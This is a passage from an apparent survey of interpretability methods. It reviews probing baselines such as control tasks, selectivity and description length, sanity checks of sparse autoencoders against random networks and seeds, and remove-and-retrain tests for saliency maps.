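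Four months later, Zhang and Bowman (2018) studied this effect directly in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They used LSTMs, which are networks that read a text word by word and carry information forward. They compared LSTMs trained on four tasks with one whose weights and word vectors were random, and varied the number of labelled sentences available to the probe. The table shows part-of-speech accuracy for probes on the first layer and for a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag.

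| Labelled sentences used | Untrained LSTM | Language model trained on 63 million sentences | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8% | 96.7% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 96.0% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

With all the labels, training the network on 63 million sentences raised its accuracy by about three percentage points over an untrained network. The gain was about eight points on a harder task with 1,327 possible tags, which come close to determining a sentence's structure. With 1% of the labels, the untrained network was less accurate than the most-frequent-tag rule.

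Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe trained on plenty of labels could recognise the words around a given word and memorise which tags went with which combinations. They trained probes to identify neighbouring words, and probes on the untrained network did better than probes on any trained one. Because the trained networks were better for tagging despite preserving less word identity, Zhang and Bowman concluded that these networks had learned some real syntax.

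The comparison also showed that the architecture alone can produce differences between layers, which were commonly attributed to training. Earlier researchers had found that the first layer of translation networks was better than the second for predicting parts of speech, and Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in untrained networks.

This comparison required no new techniques. Alain and Bengio also probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. They treated this as a known property of random transformations.

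### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) kept the trained network and randomised the labels to measure how much a probe could learn by itself. An untrained encoder shows only how well a probe can do without a trained network.

In a control task, every word in the vocabulary receives one random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, in the test sentences as well as the training sentences. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang drew the labels from the same 45 tags, with about the same frequencies as in real text. An invented example with a few familiar tags shows the difference:

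| Word | People | who | fish | sell | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | noun | pronoun | verb | verb | noun |
| Control label | adverb | noun | preposition | noun | preposition |

The control label for "fish" is the same in every sentence, whereas its real tag depends on the sentence. The control labels follow no general rule, so the label for "fish" can't be used to predict the label for "sell". The network cannot have learned them, because the experimenters made them up after it was trained. A probe can therefore predict a control label only by identifying the word from its vector and applying the label it memorized for that word during its own training. On words that were not in its training data, it can do no better than chance.

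Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They argued that a good probe should have high accuracy on the real task and low accuracy on the control task.

Their second real task was to find the word that each word depends on. For the control version, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three fixed behaviours: attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

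They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependencies, which involve pairs of words, the simplest probe was bilinear, meaning that it scores a pair by multiplying the two words' vectors with a matrix. All figures below are for ELMo's first layer, and some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

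| Task and probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Selectivity with dropout | Selectivity after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
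| Dependencies, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependencies, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

In the first two rows, the MLP tags about 40 more words correctly than the linear probe on the real task, a negligible difference in evaluation data of about 40,000 words. On the control task it gets about 8,700 more right. The MLP has a far greater capacity to memorise labels word by word, which the usual score does not reveal. Its extra 40 words on the real task are therefore poor evidence that ELMo contains part-of-speech information that a linear probe misses.

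Selectivity measures what a probe could memorise, so it is only indirect evidence of what the probe did memorise on the real task. To look for signs of that memorisation, Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs and compared their mistakes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often tagged singular names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the MLPs were combining two signals, the word's plural ending and its status as a name, into a distinction that ELMo itself might not make.

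Researchers usually constrained their probes with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training. The table shows that dropout raised selectivity for the linear and bilinear probes but had almost no effect on the MLPs, and slightly lowered it for the part-of-speech MLPs. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. For the MLP with one hidden layer, it raised part-of-speech selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy at 97.2%. Probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common at the time, were therefore much larger than the task required.

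### How selectivity changes the comparison of layers

Several groups had reported that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained LSTM layer that received ELMo's word vectors:

| Representation | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy | MLP selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
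| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The first layer has the highest accuracy, but the second has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it as a shortcut. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy would be weak evidence that it represents parts of speech better. In another post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt noted that the figures do not confirm this explanation and only reopen the question.

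In the same table, an MLP probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained baseline, which has random weights. But probes on the second layer are much worse at memorising random labels, so their similar accuracy on the real labels more probably depends on something ELMo learned.

The bilinear dependency probe is more selective on the first layer (6.7) than on the second (6.2), although the paper describes the second layer as more selective for every probe and both tasks.

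These comparisons also reveal a weakness in the measure, because control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Subtracting a linear probe's selectivity from its accuracy gives control accuracies of 75.7% on the untrained layer, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, although the type of probe is the same each time. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised a similar objection. Its new prompt-based probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned the assumption that a probe's accuracy on random labels depends on the probe alone.

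### The argument for using the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that probes should be simple. They proposed that the aim of probing is to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing a representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Nobody can calculate the second term directly, but the average prediction error of any probe, expressed in bits, is at least as large. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information:

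$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_{\text{probe}}(T \mid R)$$

To measure how much information the representation contains, a researcher should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter bound. Asking whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task is then a false choice, since a probe can only learn to predict the labels if the representation contains the information.

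Pimentel and his colleagues also criticised control tasks. A control task gives each word a single label, even though real words can be ambiguous, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. They argued that rewarding selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although people learn words partly by memorising them. They read the "Systems" mistakes as a sign that the MLP was too weak rather than too strong.

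Their argument implies, as they acknowledged, that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly never gives two different sentences the same vectors, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from the vectors. The vectors must then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. In his post on control tasks, Hewitt gave the example of a camera, which nobody thinks has learned to classify images just because a classifier can learn from its photographs.

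Alain and Bengio had already drawn a different lesson from the same mathematics, that a network's layers make information convenient to use but cannot add any. To illustrate this, they printed a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph lets a person recognise the lion in time to escape.

Pimentel and colleagues accepted that BERT might make grammatical information easier to extract, but urged researchers to define "easier" precisely. Their experiments show why a definition is needed. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. English parts of speech had 3.61 bits of uncertainty to begin with. Probes left 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so BERT's advantage was 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven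 languages. In theory it can never do worse, because its vectors also identify the word. Where it did worse, the probes had failed to extract information that was present, even though the researchers trained fifty for each estimate and kept the best.

Part-of-speech tagging is thus a poor test of what BERT adds, because a word's usual tag is nearly always right. BERT did better than fastText at labelling dependency relations, such as subject or object, in all eleven languages, but never by more than about 12%.

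### Measuring the effort of extraction

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) had proposed a measure of how easily labels can be predicted from a network's vectors a month earlier. In its setup, Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the vectors make the labels easy to predict, a short message is enough. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the message must also contain the information he needs to reproduce it.

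One way to include that cost is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on it and use the probe to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at positions $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

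where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A probe that learns from few examples keeps the message short. Their other method, the variational code, charges directly for describing the probe's weights. Voita and Titov pointed out that earlier researchers had approximated both ideas by hand, Zhang and Bowman by giving their probes less data and Hewitt and Liang by making them smaller.

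They repeated the ELMo experiment with the MLP that has two hidden layers, the kind with low selectivity. Lengths are for the variational code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, control labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

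On the first layer, the accuracies for real and random labels differ by less than six percentage points, but the random labels need more than five times as many bits. On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random labels, yet the real labels still need fewer bits. Voita and Titov found that code lengths stayed stable across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy could lead to different conclusions depending on the design. Measuring code length therefore removes much of the need to tune a probe by hand.

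Description length does not settle which layer is better for parts of speech. The real labels have the shortest description length on the first layer, which supports the old ranking by accuracy, but the gap between real and random labels is widest on the second, which supports the ranking by selectivity.

### Nonsense words

Random labels can show that a probe is able to memorise words, but a probe may also take other shortcuts. The structural probe is meant to find syntax, but meaning also helps predict which words belong together. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested the probe on sentences with almost no meaning, which they called Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem.

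They trained probes on ordinary English, then replaced many of the words in the test sentences with invented ones that had the right grammatical endings, which left the correct trees unchanged. A probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well.

They also used a probe from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), which fits the same function as the structural probe but optimises for correct links. Its score on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. All three models still beat the baselines, BERT by 20.4 points. They scored the structural probe by how well predicted distances correlated with true ones. On this measure, BERT's lead over a rule that predicts the most common tree for each sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 achieved by joining each word to the next.

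Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that results from such probes do not support claims about syntax, because the probes also use meaning. They did not conclude that these models lack syntax. The probes had never seen invented words in training, so the fault may lie with the probes. A fairer test would also have trained them on nonsense sentences, but that required more invented words than Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had. They noted that Hewitt and Manning had been more reserved about their findings than many of the researchers who cited them.

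### What researchers agreed on and what they did not

It is now settled that a probe's raw accuracy needs a baseline. Pimentel and colleagues agreed with Hewitt and Liang on this, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Researchers still use the tools from this period. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task to put its part-of-speech results in context, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses description length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents selectivity as an established check.

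How powerful a probe should be is still unresolved, because one side was measuring whether information is present in a network and the other how easy it is to extract. The strongest probe is the best test of whether information is present, but a network that preserves its input nearly always contains it. Measuring ease of extraction requires deciding what counts as easy, and selectivity and description length can rank the same two layers differently. Neither measure shows whether the network uses the information. Testing that requires experiments that change the network's activations.

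Newer kinds of probe need different controls. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes made by subtracting the average activation for one set of prompts from the average for another. Such a probe has no hidden layers to shrink and is not fitted to the examples used to score it, so memorising labels is not the main risk. The paper argues that work on these probes lacks the discipline of the earlier literature, and compares its results with those from random labels and random directions.

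## Sparse autoencoders tested on random networks and random directions

In 2023, when research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models was beginning, Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs trained on a one-layer model with SAEs trained on a random version of it. The latents from the trained model scored clearly higher for interpretability. From 2025, other researchers ran similar tests on larger models and found that several standard scores were nearly the same for trained and random networks.

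### From one-layer models to commercial ones

Researchers first applied SAEs to small language models, where they found latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. OpenAI did the same for GPT-4 in June, and in August Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

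Researchers were also redesigning the SAE. The original penalty grows with the size of every activation, so it weakens latents that should be strongly active as well as suppressing those that should be inactive. Most later designs control the number of active latents in another way.

| Design | Date | How it keeps most latents inactive |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 2023 | Adds the sum of all activations to the loss |
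| Gated | April 2024 | Decides which latents are active separately from how active they are |
| TopK | June 2024 | Keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token (a word or part of a word) |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero |
| BatchTopK | December 2024 | Keeps an average of $k$ activations per token across a batch, so some tokens get more than others |
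| Matryoshka | 2025 | Nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, each of which must rebuild the activations |

Researchers judged the new designs mainly by how accurately each one rebuilt activations with a given number of active latents. They later added other scores, and SAEBench, a benchmark from December 2024, combines eight of them.

### Splitting and absorption

Even a well-trained SAE may divide a model's activations in unwanted ways. In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. In feature absorption, a general latent stops activating wherever a more specific latent is active, because the specific latent also encodes the general feature.

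The training loss encourages absorption. Suppose a network has one direction for "animal" and another at right angles to it for "dog", and both have strength 1 whenever a text mentions a dog. Two latents, one for each direction, can rebuild this activation exactly with a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can do the same with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The penalty on total activation therefore favours the single latent, as does any limit on the number of active latents. The "animal" latent then does not activate on dogs, and anyone relying on its description might conclude that the network does not treat dogs as animals.

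Splitting makes it harder to say whether two SAEs have learned the same features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which one latent splits into several that keep its direction but are active on separate inputs. If there are four and they share the original's activity equally, each has a similarity of 1 with the original by direction but only 0.5 by activation. The paper also proves that two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together.

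### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models released for research, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A transformer is the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. It first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token, and then passes these vectors through its layers. For each model size they compared five versions:

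- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of its training, before it had learned anything
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- a control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred

They scored the latents with automated descriptions, as Cunningham and colleagues had done, but used a task that takes less compute than predicting activations. In this task, called fuzzing, they gave a language model a latent's description and passages with certain tokens marked, and had it judge whether the marked tokens had activated the latent. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5.

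| Measure | Trained compared with random models |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing score, and a similar score for whole passages | Similar, with the gap narrowing in larger models |
| Accuracy of reconstruction | Broadly similar |
| Variety of tokens that activate a latent | Grows with depth in trained models but not in random ones |

On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models, which fits the earlier result on one-layer models. Heap and his co-authors did not compare the versions on a common fourth measure, the effect of the SAE's errors on the model's predictions. A random model predicts so badly that replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstructions makes little difference.

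A random network still gives the same token the same embedding each time, which helps to explain the high scores. An SAE can use this consistency to learn latents that respond to single words, and these are easy to describe. One latent from an untrained model responded to "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical equipment or running shoes. Another, from a randomised model, responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". The scores collapse in the control, which removes the consistent embeddings.

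To detect the difference, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of the tokens that activated each latent. Entropy is zero if a latent responds to one token and three bits if it responds equally to eight. In random models the entropy was usually low, and latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Trained models also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. The average interpretability score doesn't distinguish these latents from those that respond to only a few tokens.

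The same score can also fail to reveal a poor SAE. When the researchers trained one with a dictionary only twice as wide as the activations and only four active latents per token, its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its interpretability scores were similar to those of the much larger SAEs.

One possible reason an SAE can separate features in a random network is that language is already a sparse mixture of features, and random layers preserve it. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and the columns of $D$ are their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but leaves $z$ intact. Another is that random layers make their inputs sparser. The researchers found some support for both explanations in toy experiments and left open which matters more. In earlier experiments on chess, SAEs extracted meaningful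 structure much better from trained transformers than from random ones. This may be because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces, need not correspond to anything sparse in the input.

### Data with 3,200 known features

Nobody knows the true dictionary of features for a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the right number of latents and the right average number of active latents.

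They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always predicting the average. To measure recovery, they compared each true feature with the latent closest to it in direction.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features.

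In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The abstract of the paper's first version gave a single figure of 9% for SAEs in general, which hid the large difference between designs.

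SAEs with equal explained variance can therefore have very different recovery rates. A rough calculation shows how an SAE can rebuild activations from the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it, and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. If each of 20 such choices removed 12% of what was left, less than a tenth would remain. An SAE must choose all its latents in one step, which is harder, but it can also adjust their directions.

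TopK's success shows that the task was possible, at least when features were equally common. Korznikov and his co-authors suggest that a fixed limit on active latents for every token leaves less room for alternative solutions. They also tested the designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. TopK again came closest to the true features, with an average best similarity of 0.644 at 20 active latents, against 0.309 to 0.441 for the others. At that setting, ranking the designs by explained variance gave the same order as ranking them by recovery. At 100 active latents, only BatchTopK and JumpReLU swapped places, and they were nearly tied on both measures. Explained variance can therefore still be useful for comparing designs, even though a high value does not guarantee the right features.

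### SAEs with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by preventing part of an SAE's encoder or decoder from learning freely.

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use them.
- **Frozen encoder.** Each latent responds to a random pattern in the activations. Training can change only its threshold and its direction.
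- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The soft-frozen baseline came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of its training steps, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, although most of its directions had barely moved.

The researchers compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs on explained variance, an automated interpretability score, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing trains a small classifier on the one latent that best separates examples of a concept from other text. For causal editing, they replaced, for example, some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still saying that its people spoke French. The causal editing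 score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
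| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on interpretability and the fully trained one scored 0.90, while guessing would score 0.5. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7. TopK had no special advantage on real activations, and its baselines came similarly close to the fully trained version.

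According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the headline figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder came close on probing and did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two designs, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the baselines equalled full training.

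The soft-frozen SAE's directions can also still change substantially during training. A unit-length direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a perpendicular component of length 0.6. This leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the perpendicular component to 0.31. Under that limit, probing accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, which is better evidence that these scores depend little on learned directions.

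In two of the three settings, the editing score could hardly have separated good SAEs from bad ones. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to change the chosen fact but leaves all the others alone. On Llama, one frozen baseline had zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. Scores on the later Gemma layer were in the same narrow range, so the near-ties there are weak evidence about either kind of SAE.

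### What a failed null test shows

Guided backpropagation failed the saliency tests because its maps hardly changed. By contrast, an SAE trained on a random network produces different latents from one trained on a real network, even though the scores stay the same. The examples from Pythia suggest that the latents differ considerably.

The failure is therefore a finding about the metrics. If an SAE is about as likely to get a high interpretability score on a random network as on a trained one, the score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned, though it may still have done so. Heap and his co-authors changed their title to reflect this. The January 2025 version was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the later title names the metrics. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of current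 evaluation and not a verdict on SAEs.

Averaging is part of the problem, because a score that gives every latent equal weight can look good even if the latents an analyst will meet most often are poor. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on each input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The latents that contributed most were also less interpretable and more often near-duplicates of each other.

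On artificial data with known features, three SAE designs missed nearly all the features under conditions that should have favoured them, so SAE training can learn the wrong dictionary. It is less clear how often this happens in language models, because the artificial features were independent of each other and the result depended heavily on the SAE design.

The frozen baselines provide some evidence of both kinds. They are not pure null tests, because the network is trained and part of each SAE still learns from it, so a good score could come from real structure that the trainable part has found. But for someone who wants a single latent that identifies a concept, the probing result directly measures usefulness. Learning the directions raised accuracy from 0.692 to 0.721. This comparison does not establish whether either figure is competitive with an ordinary linear probe.

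### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE finds the features a network uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed, the number that determines their random starting weights. When two SAEs with 131,000 latents were trained on one component of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents had a counterpart in the other SAE. Paulo and Belrose found similar disagreement in three language models. On these real activations, TopK SAEs, which did best on artificial data, depended on the seed more than ReLU SAEs did, even when both had the same number of active latents.

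The 30% figure depends on which SAEs are compared. In a post on the same work, their research group, EleutherAI, reported an overlap of about 53% in another comparison and found that narrower SAEs agree more. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used three seeds on the smallest Pythia model and counted a latent as stable if both other SAEs contained one with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The stable share was 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. In the last case, this was partly because most of the SAE's latents were hardly ever active.

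In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a close match. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

Removing unstable latents had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the experimenters removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often. Automated descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents mentioned phrases far more often than descriptions of unstable ones.

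The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a lower-dimensional subspace of activation space that was much the same from one seed to the next, so these latents were not just noise. Two SAEs can cover the same subspace with different latents, just as two pairs of axes with no axis in common can describe every point on a sheet of paper equally well.

The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrestricted directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 nearly every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace can cause the instability, but not that it causes every unstable latent in a language model.

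Measuring the stability of latents across several seeds can also detect a failure that automated interpretability scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, but many latents still received high scores for their descriptions.

A latent can be stable without being correct. The loss favours absorption whatever the seed, so different runs could reproduce the same misleading latent. A more stable SAE can also reconstruct less accurately. On GPT-2, a ReLU SAE with 62 active latents had 81% stable latents and an explained variance of 0.833, compared with 52% and 0.892 for a TopK SAE with 64 active latents.

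Training many SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues found that six statistics from a single run could rank a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to be the most reliable. A crowded region might offer more chances of an accidental match, so they checked whether the matched latents were active on the same tokens. The typical correlation was 0.90, and it was highest in the most crowded regions.

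### What more training data buys

Researchers usually train SAEs on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this data is necessary. They trained four SAE designs on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million.

The extra data made little difference to most benchmark scores. Reconstruction was already close to its final level at 25 million tokens, and probing with a single latent was about as accurate at 5 million as at 500 million. Interpretability scores rose in some configurations and fell in others. More data did not steadily reduce absorption, and SAEs trained on less data often did better.

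The latents themselves kept changing. For the table below, the researchers paired each latent with one in the 500-million-token SAE, once by comparing encoders and once by comparing decoders. The middle column gives the share of latents with the same partner in both comparisons. The last column counts only partners with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both.

| SAE on Gemma 2 2B | Same partner | Close match |
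|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 5 million tokens | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU, 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU, 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK, 5 million tokens | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK, 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK, 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Two latents can be partners without responding to similar things. One latent in the smaller ReLU SAE responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In another pair, with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives.

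These figures may overstate how well the latents would agree across seeds. In two of the three example pairs, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which contain thousands of latents. This is very unlikely to happen by chance and suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights.

Whether SAE training has reached diminishing returns thus depends on the measure. Someone who wants good reconstructions could stop at a tenth of the usual data or less, while someone who wants to treat individual latents as discoveries has reason to continue. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents when the amounts are large enough, provided that training succeeds and the loss has a single best dictionary. Features that share a small subspace may violate the second condition, because several dictionaries can describe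 them equally well. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share fell early in training, then levelled off, and was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

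## Tests that remove or change what an explanation points to

Researchers can test an explanation more directly than with a null test by removing or changing what it points to. If a map, a probe or a latent identifies something a network relies on, this should alter the network's behaviour more than doing the same to a similar amount of something else. The comparison is needed because almost any damage alters a network's behaviour.

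### Removing pixels and retraining

The simplest test for saliency maps is to blank out the pixels a map ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Samek and colleagues had proposed this by 2017. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that accuracy may fall just because the network was not trained on images with so many blank pixels. When they blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the useful information.

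Their test, remove-and-retrain, builds on this. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The better the ranking, the less accurate the new network should be.

They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as inputs were removed, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones remained.

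The main experiment used 540 altered versions of three photograph collections, with five networks trained on each version. The table shows the networks' accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap (bird species) | Food 101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
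| Gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
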